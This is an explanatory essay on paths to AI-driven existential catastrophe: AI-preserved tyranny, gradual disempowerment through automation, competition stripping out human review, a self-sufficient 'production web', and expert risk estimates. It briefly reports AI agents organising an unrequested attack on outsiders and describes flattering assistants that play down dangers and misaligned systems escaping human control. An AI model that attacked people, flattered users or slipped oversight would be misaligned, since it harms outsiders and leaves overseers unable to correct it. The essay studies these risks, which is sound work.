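Dictators also die, and their heirs may quarrel or change course. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that very advanced AI could preserve a ruler's aims after his death. He could leave instructions to an AI system, store many exact copies of it and have them check one another for changes, so that his aims lasted as long as the machines did. The system would have to apply his wishes faithfully to circumstances he had never imagined, and nobody knows how to build one that could. Automating only the army and the civil service would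 leave succession largely unsolved.

AI can also help a government's opponents. Dissidents can use it to translate leaked documents or organise in secret, and earlier research cited by Beraja and colleagues found that social media had helped protest movements. But the government has the cameras, the identity records and usually more computing power. If it replaced workers and soldiers with AI, opponents could also no longer put pressure on it by refusing to work or fight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, however, that a successful cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker control of it. A small group of skilled opponents might then be able to force change even if a general strike no longer could.

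Rival states are a different kind of obstacle, because automating one country's army and offices doesn't remove them. A government would need a large and lasting lead over every other power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could turn a small lead into a large one if growth itself keeps speeding up. Suppose a country's output is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the date in years and T is the date at which the formula would reach infinity. If a rival follows the same curve a year behind, the leader's output is

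1 + 1/(T − t)

times the rival's. Ten years before T the leader is 10% ahead, one year before T it has twice the rival's output, and one month before T it has 13 times as much. With steady exponential growth, the ratio would never change.

Real economic growth would hit limits long before it became infinite, and a rival might copy or steal the technology. A much larger economy also doesn't guarantee control. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous. A worldwide tyranny therefore seems much harder to establish than a long-lasting national one. But rivals protect humanity's prospects only if at least one of them stays free, because several permanent tyrannies that left one another alone would also be an existential catastrophe.

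A ruler who replaced people with AI would also have to trust the AI. A LessWrong comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seized power this way would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, because few humans would be able to control them. This risk grows as AI replaces more people. It might deter a cautious ruler, but it is little comfort to everyone else, because if the systems turned against him, there might be no army or civil service left to stop them.

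## Could many useful deployments add up to a loss of human control?

People could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without anybody trying to take it from them. This could happen through many small replacements, as companies, governments and households each use AI in place of people because it is cheaper or does the job better. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this loss of human control could become irreversible, which would make it an existential catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes their case at greater length and adds that the loss could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

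### Why do institutions serve people?

Economies, governments and cultures mostly produce things people want, although they often fail badly. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons for this. People deliberately influence institutions by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to do their work, so they can't neglect people completely. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has existed without it.

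A café customer, for instance, gets her coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and she can afford it because somebody pays her for her own work. Nobody in the chain needs to care about her. Across the whole US economy, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*, pay for work has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. (The two figures overlap, since workers spend much of their pay. Some measures of the first have fallen since 2000.)

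The next claim is that AI could end this dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI might be able to do those too. If pay for work fell from 60% of GDP to 5%, a strike would stop very little, and most households would have much less to spend unless they got money another way. Companies would then have less reason to make what those households wanted.

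Wages might not give much warning. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse before it has taken over the last. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to replace. If few students train as translators, for example, publishers will need translation software sooner than they otherwise would.

AI could also make institutions better at doing harm. A company that sells something dangerous may struggle to hire good people, but it would have no such trouble with AI workers that followed instructions.

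### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose influence over the economy while growing richer. As an invented example, suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and households buy 70 of them. AI then raises output to 1,000. If households now buy 140, they get twice as much as before, but their share of output has fallen from 70% to 14%. Most of the rest might go into data centres and power stations that serve other AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

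If households could spend only 35 units, they would be half as rich as before in an economy ten times as large. This is absolute disempowerment. It could also happen through higher prices if automated companies outbid people for land and energy, and in the extreme case people could no longer afford food.

Relative disempowerment is harder to recognise as a catastrophe, and many people would probably vote for it if it doubled their income. *Gradual Disempowerment* still counts it as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer use most of its resources for its own aims. Under the definition of existential risk as a permanent and drastic loss of prospects, relative disempowerment counts only if people could not later reclaim those resources.

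### How one loss could lead to another

Influence between institutions can do harm, though it might also let a healthy institution keep a failing one in check. Governments regulate markets and public opinion influences governments, but tobacco companies also spent decades using their profits to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking.

Repairing one institution can also put more strain on another. If AI took most people's jobs, a government could tax the profits of AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would solve the immediate economic problem, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes or work.

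The argument about culture is more speculative. Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, so a movement that ruined its members tended to die out. AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas without any followers. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives an example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. People posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, and people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining.

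### How competition can remove human review

Each company can gain by removing human checks even if all of them lose when they all do so. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 banks approve loans with the same AI model, which has a hidden flaw. Each bank pays $1 million a year for a team that checks some of the decisions. Each team has an independent 20% chance of finding the flaw within the year. If any team finds it, the supplier corrects it for everyone. If no team does, every bank loses $3 million.

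With all 20 teams at work, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 98.8%. If one bank closes its team, it saves $1 million, and the chance of finding the flaw falls only to 98.6%, which adds about $9,000 to the bank's expected loss. The other banks can make the same calculation. Even the last bank with a team would save money by closing it, because a 20% chance of preventing a $3 million loss is worth only $600,000.

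Once all the teams are gone, each bank loses $3 million, compared with an expected cost of about $1.03 million if they had all kept their teams. The banks might not realise this for a long time, because reported errors would fall to zero, which would look like evidence that the model worked well.

The banks could address this by jointly paying for an inspection team, or a regulator could require checks. If the banks used different models, they might notice the flaw by comparing decisions. But they would have to see the need for such measures before the flaw caused damage, and after several years without review they might have few people left who could do the checking.

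### The production web

Critch and Russell take this kind of competition to its extreme in a story about a "production web" of automated companies. It begins with software that advises managers and soon does their jobs. Prices fall, quality of life improves in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Disaster then follows in four steps.

1. AI spreads while it is useful to the people who adopt it.
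2. Control passes to AI little by little. Automated companies work faster than others and prefer to trade with companies that are equally fast, so firms that keep human workers fall behind.
3. People can't agree on when to slow this process down, or by how much.
4. Automated companies in materials, construction, energy, freight and manufacturing come to supply one another with everything they need. They no longer depend on people as workers or customers, and what they do becomes harmful.

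By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. Farmland, drinking water and even oxygen begin to run out. In the worst case humanity dies out, and in the best case people manage to shut the companies down and then endure decades of hardship.

The first three steps have precedents. Critch and Russell point to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate. The fourth step needs a much stronger assumption, that robots could mine the materials, build the power stations, make the chips and repair one another without human help. No group of companies is close to this today. Shareholders, courts and armies would also have to be unable to intervene, because an owner could still close a company that needs no workers.

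Even if automated companies didn't form a self-sufficient web, people who relied on them for food and no longer knew how to produce it themselves might hesitate to shut them down, even if they were doing serious damage. This reluctance could make the harm last a long time, but it doesn't explain why the companies would continue until people died out.

### Slow damage before a sudden collapse

Small harms could also lead to a catastrophe by making society more fragile. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive view, a single superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. On the accumulative view, smaller harms from many systems weaken society over time, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

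Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake recordings have destroyed trust in the news, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, people who no longer believe official announcements riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

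Such damage could raise the risk of permanent collapse even if blackouts on this scale became no more common. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of one is always 2% a year. If a healthy society has a 0.1% chance of never recovering from such a blackout, its yearly risk of permanent collapse is 1 in 50,000. If years of damage raise the chance of never recovering to 5%, the yearly risk becomes 1 in 1,000, which is 50 times as high. The 5% would be the hardest of these numbers to justify.

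Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local failure can quickly spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic supports her claim that shocks can spread worldwide, but it is poor evidence that they can be irreversible. Global connections also helped scientists share the virus's genome and develop vaccines within a year.

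The accumulative view and gradual disempowerment are easy to confuse, but people living through them would experience different things. Kasirzadeh describes a society that breaks down. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the economy might be booming and public services running well while people had less and less say in either. A government that watched only for signs of crisis could miss this loss of influence.

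### What people already hand over to AI

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which uses records from ADP, a large payroll company. It found a 13% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, since generative AI came into wide use. More experienced workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline.

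By contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records up to 2024. Both studies can be right, because employers may stop hiring beginners before they change anything for existing staff.

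A shortage of jobs for beginners could eventually leave companies without experienced people to check what AI does. But a 13% decline limited to one age group and some occupations is far short of the disappearance of most paid work.

Companies have also begun to use agents. In a mid-2025 survey for McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, 23% of respondents said their organisation was scaling up agents somewhere in the business, and another 39% said it was experimenting with them. No more than 10% reported scaling up agents in any one part of the business, such as IT or marketing. The survey doesn't show how much authority the agents had. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have gone much further in their own research.

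There is some direct evidence that people check AI less carefully as it improves. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations about job applications. Recruiters given a better AI spent less time on each application and assessed them less accurately than recruiters given a worse one. Companies also have a reason to cut back on human review when it slows them down, as it does at Anthropic.

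People can lose skills too. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found such growths in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

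People can take an AI system's advice without losing power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) distinguishes deference from what it calls situational disempowerment, in which relying on AI distorts a person's view of reality or leads them to judgements that aren't really their own. A patient who follows good medical advice may gain more control over her life. The number of tasks people delegate therefore doesn't measure how much influence they have lost.

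This evidence is only weakly relevant to the claim of permanent disempowerment. It supports the early steps, in which employers need fewer people for some work and reviewers become less attentive. But companies can hire people again, and doctors can practise without AI. No study has found a large institution that tried to take back control from AI and failed.

### Would the owners of AI stay in charge?

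Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI did all the work, the income would go to the people who own the companies and machines. They could have AI invest it for them, so they would not need any special skill to keep up. AI systems might one day earn wages, but people could tax those wages heavily. Competition might also push wages down to almost nothing, since software workers are easy to copy.

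The economist Tyler Cowen seems to hold a similar view, that people will control each AI system because they will own it. Zvi Mowshowitz attributes this view to him in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and thinks it is wrong. He expects many owners to let their systems act alone, because owners who insist on approving decisions will lose money to those who don't.

Owners have lost control before. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Similarly, the British king doesn't decide how the government spends tax money, even though the tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs.

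These examples show that today's owners could lose their position, but in each case other people took their place. Monarchs also lost much of their power in open conflict, whereas the argument is about a decline that goes unnoticed. The dispute is about whether legal ownership will continue to give people practical control of AI. A human remains in charge if an owner can still stop using the software and replace it.

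Davidson accepts, though, that most people could lose their economic power, since only a small fraction own enough to live on. An AI system that faithfully serves one person can also weaken another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated an assistant that helped one person in a small grid world while a bystander was present. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to infer and pursue its user's goal, it disempowered the bystander in 96% of the generated environments. When it tried to increase its user's influence over the environment, the figure was 27%. A grid world is much simpler than an economy, but an AI system's obedience to its owner doesn't guarantee protection for anyone else.

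### Could people vote for a different outcome?

People would notice if they lost their jobs, and in a democracy they could vote to tax AI and share the proceeds. Davidson also argues that a society gradually losing control would have time to study the problem and respond, with help from AI, whereas after a coup it may be too late to act.

Pensioners are an encouraging example. They do little paid work, yet democracies protect their pensions, partly because they vote. Mowshowitz finds the case for gradual disempowerment convincing but doubts that the link between taxation and political representation is crucial to it.

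*Gradual Disempowerment* replies that limits on AI would cost money, and the more they cost, the harder companies would try to get round them. A country that protected its citizens' role might also fall behind one that didn't. The richest and strongest countries could then be the ones whose people had the least influence. Mowshowitz adds that if governments can't agree to make a few companies pause AI development, they will find it much harder to restrain the use of AI by millions.

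There may also be less time than "gradual" implies. In a summary of the argument that Mowshowitz cites, Benjamin Todd thought the process might take 5 to 10 years. Parliaments have sometimes taken longer than that to regulate a new technology. But people who regard AI as a normal technology expect it to spread roughly as slowly as electricity did, and if it does, voters will have several elections in which to change course.

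Voting would be enough only if governments kept obeying voters whose work they didn't need. Pensioners are only a partial test of this, because they live among workers and soldiers whom the state does need, many of whom are the pensioners' own children. No democracy has ever had an electorate made up almost entirely of people whose work the state didn't need.

### Would AI warn people in time?

A sufficiently capable and honest AI system could warn its users that they were about to lose control. Davidson finds it hard to see why the presidents and chief executives with the most advanced AI would ignore this warning, since heeding it would protect their own power. They would also be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that a future in which AI developers solve alignment but everyone still loses control is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a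 catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

One reply is that competition may prevent leaders from acting on a warning. Suppose one company tells its AI to do whatever makes the company strongest, while its rival adds the condition that people must understand and approve every major decision. If approval takes a week and the first company's AI decides in seconds, the cautious company will lose business, even if both boards know that this is leading to a loss of human control. But the cautious company may survive with a smaller share of the market, and a law could impose the same condition on both. The reply works only where a slower organisation can't survive the competition, which is more plausible in war than in most kinds of business.

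Customers might also prefer an AI system that doesn't warn them. Davidson develops this possibility while trying to make the strongest case for a view he doubts. He imagines about 20 leading AI developers and hundreds of firms that adapt their models. Most customers choose assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers, and companies stop investing in honesty because few people pay for it. Some people still want the truth, but they are reluctant to start AI companies, and their share of the economy shrinks. OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update was popular in its trial, which gives this story some support, but the public ridicule that followed counts against it.

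*Who's in Charge?* describes a related danger. Teams of people and AI could be efficient enough to outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work no longer reflected human values. A growing share of important work would then move away from what people want, although a person was nominally involved in all of it.

Both sides therefore assume that AI could give a useful warning. They disagree about whether honest advice will remain widely available and whether people who follow it can stay in business. The meaning of "aligned" also matters. An AI system that serves a ministry faithfully might help it grow and resist reform without warning the minister that her own role had become a formality.

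### Is handing over control always a loss?

Some people would welcome a world in which AI made most of the decisions. Davidson points out that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to better-motivated, more capable AI. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its own *Gradual Disempowerment* profile, accepts that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with happy people in an expertly managed society. It worries that humanity might hand over control unintentionally, in a way few people would endorse, perhaps to systems without conscious experiences.

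Such a handover would not be an existential catastrophe on the definition used here if people chose it, understood it and could reverse it. But reversing it would take know-how as well as a legal right. A city that wanted to run its own water supply again after software had done the work for thirty years would find that most of the engineers who knew how had retired.

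## How likely is an existential outcome?

No technology has caused an existential catastrophe, so researchers can't calculate a rate from past cases. Instead, they look at technologies that did less damage, ask experts for their opinions, or estimate the probability of each step towards a disaster and multiply the probabilities. Their estimates range from a fraction of a percent to well over 10%, and almost all combine the risk from uses that companies and governments choose with every other risk from AI.

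### CFCs, bombs and fossil fuels

Early refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found a substitute, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which don't burn and are hardly toxic. Midgley demonstrated this to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by breathing in some of the gas and blowing out a candle with it. Over the following decades manufacturers also used CFCs in air conditioners, spray cans and foam.

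In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs slowly rise into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life on the ground from most of that ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but there was still no worldwide limit in 1985, when British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. No model had predicted that. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, it took effect in 1989, and later amendments phased CFCs out. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

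In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues modelled a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which CFC production grew by 3% a year. In the model, global ozone fell 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065. Losses that large would probably have been a global catastrophe, though nothing in the results suggests extinction. The model assumes that people would have kept making CFCs for decades while the damage grew, which is hard to believe.

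Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, concluded in his Nobel lecture that "mankind has been extremely lucky" that chemical companies built their products around chlorine instead of bromine. A bromine atom destroys dozens of times as much ozone as a chlorine atom. If the companies had chosen bromine, he argued, a catastrophic ozone hole would have opened everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. Nobody had considered what either element would do to the ozone layer when the industry made its choice.

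Physicists understood the main danger of nuclear weapons in advance. In June 1945, a month before the first test, scientists on the American bomb project warned in the Franck Report that using the bomb would lead to an arms race. But they missed that smoke from a nuclear war could darken the sky over much of the Northern Hemisphere, which Crutzen and John Birks pointed out only in 1982.

Scientists also knew early that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet, but fossil fuel companies disputed it in public. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide increased, and Exxon's own scientists were forecasting the warming by the late 1970s. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes found in 2023 that 63 to 83% of Exxon's forecasts were accurate. Yet Exxon spent years telling the public that the science was too uncertain.

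Earlier research would have helped with CFCs, but it would have helped much less with fossil fuels, because the companies already had the research and a reason to ignore it. AI executives have been more open than the oil companies were, since several have publicly warned of extinction, but they have mostly continued developing AI and cited competition from their rivals as the reason.

### What can survivors learn from their past?

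These cases show that an ordinary product can threaten the whole world without anyone intending it, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because few people write histories of the thousands of chemicals and machines that came into wide use without posing such a threat.

A fairer count would include every technology comparable to AI. If there have been n of them and none caused an existential catastrophe, the usual statistical test rules out any risk r per technology for which the chance of seeing no catastrophe, (1 − r)ⁿ, is below 5%. This excludes risks above about 3% if n = 100, but only those above about 26% if n = 10. Neither limit is reassuring, and people could disagree about which technologies are comparable to software that does research.

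The count also has a more basic flaw, which is that only survivors can make it. Imagine 1,000 planets where a technology carries a 1% risk of extinction and another 1,000 where it carries a 90% risk. About 990 of the low-risk planets survive, and about 100 of the high-risk ones. Historians on every surviving planet find no extinction in their records, so they can't tell from the records which kind of planet they live on. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

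Some philosophers reply that survival is still evidence of low risk, since about nine in ten of the surviving planets are low-risk. That figure assumes equal numbers of low-risk and high-risk planets at the start, and nobody knows the real mix. Near misses are more useful evidence because people live to record them, although someone still has to judge how close each one came to disaster.

### What experts estimate

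The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. The latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. The project wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and 10% replied, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. In one question, AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in the 2023 survey.

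The researchers' estimates varied widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania quotes figures from what is evidently the same survey, in which a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. The question also set no date, so one researcher's 10% might cover the next 20 years and another's the next 500.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey, objecting that many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. The wording of the extinction question doesn't seem to have affected the average much in 2024, since the mean across three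 versions was 18.2%.

The people who chose to answer the AI Impacts survey may still be unrepresentative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median answer of between 40 and 60% to a similar question. The AI Impacts survey may also have missed people who worry more than most, because frontier companies publish less at the venues it draws on. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, one of these companies, puts the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

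For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds, in this case three, and read one another's reasons between rounds. For each risk in their own field, the specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. For 18 of the 24 risks, their average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments took no new precautions.

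A "catastrophe" in this study can be far smaller than an existential catastrophe. More than a million deaths would count, as would a financial loss above $100 billion, a threshold Hurricane Katrina exceeded in 2005. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030. They also caution that their specialists have no proven record as forecasters and may have volunteered because they were unusually worried.

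In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters exchanged arguments over several months. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. AI has since passed at least one milestone sooner than most of the forecasters expected, which is some reason to think these numbers are too low.

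In a later project, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate for the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Their estimates for extinction or some other very bad outcome within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the institute's newer expert panel expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, though a technology that important could still be safe.

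None of these studies isolates the uses that companies and governments choose. The closest is the Delphi panel's category of "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race to build and apply AI for advantage. The specialists gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or 7% with practical, cost-effective precautions. But this category includes building AI as well as using it, and the estimates use the low threshold for catastrophe. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian technology site, most of the 103 researchers polled by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 placed the major risks in how people might use AI and how its spread might affect society. But worry about a kind of risk isn't an estimate of its size. The surveys establish little beyond an upper limit, since a researcher who gives 10%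 to all the dangers of AI can't consistently give more than 10% to this part of them.

### Multiplying the steps

Another way to estimate the probability is to split one route to an existential outcome into steps. The table does this, using only invented figures, for a world that comes to rely too heavily on AI during this century.

| Step | Overall estimate | In a careful world | In a hurried world |
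|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions hand most major decisions to AI | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| They drop the human checks that would catch serious errors | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| A worldwide disaster follows | 20% | 4% | 36% |
| Humanity never recovers | 5% | 1% | 9% |
| All four steps | 0.3% | 0.003% | 2.1% |

Multiplying the overall estimates gives 0.3%, or about 1 in 330. This is correct only if the steps are independent, and they probably aren't, because the same pressure to move fast affects all of them. If the world is equally likely to be careful or hurried, each overall estimate is the average of that step's chances in the two worlds. But the chance of all four steps happening is the average of 0.003% in a careful world and 2.1% in a hurried one, which is about 1%, more than three times the 0.3% estimate. If the first three steps have happened, the world is almost certainly hurried, so the chance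 of no recovery is close to 9% instead of 5%.

If routes to catastrophe tend to occur together, the chance of at least one catastrophe is lower than if they were independent. If AI companies' own use of AI, war, permanent rule and gradual loss of control each carried an independent 1% risk, that chance would be 3.9%. If they could only happen together, it would be 1%. Treating the Delphi panel's figures as independent would therefore probably overstate the total risk. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't assess this joint probability and that the outcomes are likely correlated.

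A list of steps can also omit a more direct route to extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that humanity could die out without a separate stage of collapse, so a calculation that required a collapse first would underestimate the probability of extinction.

The probability of the last step is usually the hardest to estimate, and lowering it from 5% to 0.5% makes the whole product ten times smaller. People live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so killing everyone would be difficult. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that AI could easily produce an engineered plague. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares the task to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the model. In the same article,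 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. They disagree about what a far more capable AI could do, which evidence from existing systems can't settle.

Some critics reject such numbers altogether. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no theory from which to calculate them. This is a fair criticism of the final number, but some of the steps can be checked. A regulator can find out whether banks or hospitals are dropping human checks and act on that finding without knowing the probability of extinction.

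### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but to take decades to have its full effect. After models improve, companies still have to build useful products, people have to adopt them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took around 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the flow of work instead of just replacing a steam engine with a motor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because regulation and bad experience make people cautious.

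If AI spread slowly, society would have time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, with help from familiar methods such as audits, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs. They doubt that competition always rewards recklessness, and cite self-driving cars, where firms with poor safety records have fared badly. For the dangers that remain, they favour resilience, meaning measures that help society withstand harm from any source, over restricting who can build powerful models. They write that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of trust are far more important than the catastrophes other researchers fear.

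Some recent evidence supports them. Portfolio reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, which would be a large change but far short of replacing most workers. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 also look like adaptation, since both companies changed course after their agents attacked outsiders.

Evidence from inside the AI companies is less reassuring. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude came to lead far more of the company's research within six months, and OpenAI let its tests continue despite early signs of trouble. The average speed of adoption is a poor guide to the worst case, because a catastrophe could begin with the fastest adopters, such as AI developers or armed forces, while hospitals and insurers are still running pilot projects.

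CFCs were also a normal technology, in that they spread over decades and governments adapted. But 44 years passed between Midgley's demonstration and the first serious warning that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. Slow diffusion gives people time to respond only once they have noticed the problem, and on Crutzen's account, they would have had too little time if manufacturers had used bromine instead of chlorine.

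The disagreement is narrower than it looks. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of shared views with members of the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster progress. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems.

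### Doubts about deep learning

Some sceptics think deep learning will never produce systems capable enough for the worst scenarios. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that such systems fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data, and that more data and computing power won't fix this. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of the researchers said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% thought current methods were enough. The researchers also disagreed about whether AGI already existed; 22.3% thought it did, although the poll gave everyone the same definition.

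Events in 2026 make the strongest version of this view hard to defend. AI systems have answered mathematical questions that had been open for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents also organised an attack that nobody had asked for. But the attack was the kind of odd failure Marcus describes, because it could not have raised the agents' test scores.

Limits on what deep learning can do would also protect people from some routes to an existential outcome more than others. A self-sufficient web of automated companies would need systems that could replace people at almost everything, and a permanent dictatorship would need reliable robot soldiers. An accidental war could start without either. The Patriot battery that shot down a British aircraft in 2003 did not depend on anything like today's AI. In a nuclear warning centre, unreliability makes a system more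 dangerous.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which scientists and AI executives signed in 2023, called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Critics, including the journal *Nature* in an editorial that year, replied that such talk draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming through biased decisions or constant surveillance. Some critics added that AI companies benefit from these warnings, because they promote the companies' products as all-powerful and because rules aimed at future systems would not restrict current ones.

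The best evidence on public opinion goes against the objection. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 on three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk from AI made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but they remained concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more than catastrophe did.

Researchers also seem to worry about both existential and other risks. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 120 AI experts and 400 American voters about 18 dangers. Both groups considered the existential ones less likely than economic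 or ethical harms, but much more damaging if they happened. The paper presents this as a reason to balance efforts across all kinds of risk.

None of this shows how parliaments or newspapers divide their time. According to Scripps News, politicians and major news organisations reacted with alarm when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A committee that spends a day on his warning has one less day for other problems, such as faulty welfare software.

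The objection is weakest against dangers that grow out of everyday uses, because the same rule can often address both present and future harm. Limits on police use of facial recognition, for example, protect protesters today and would make it harder for a later ruler to find them. But remedies for present and future harms sometimes compete for money and staff. Testing in a laboratory whether a model could help design a weapon does not help a job applicant rejected by a biased program.

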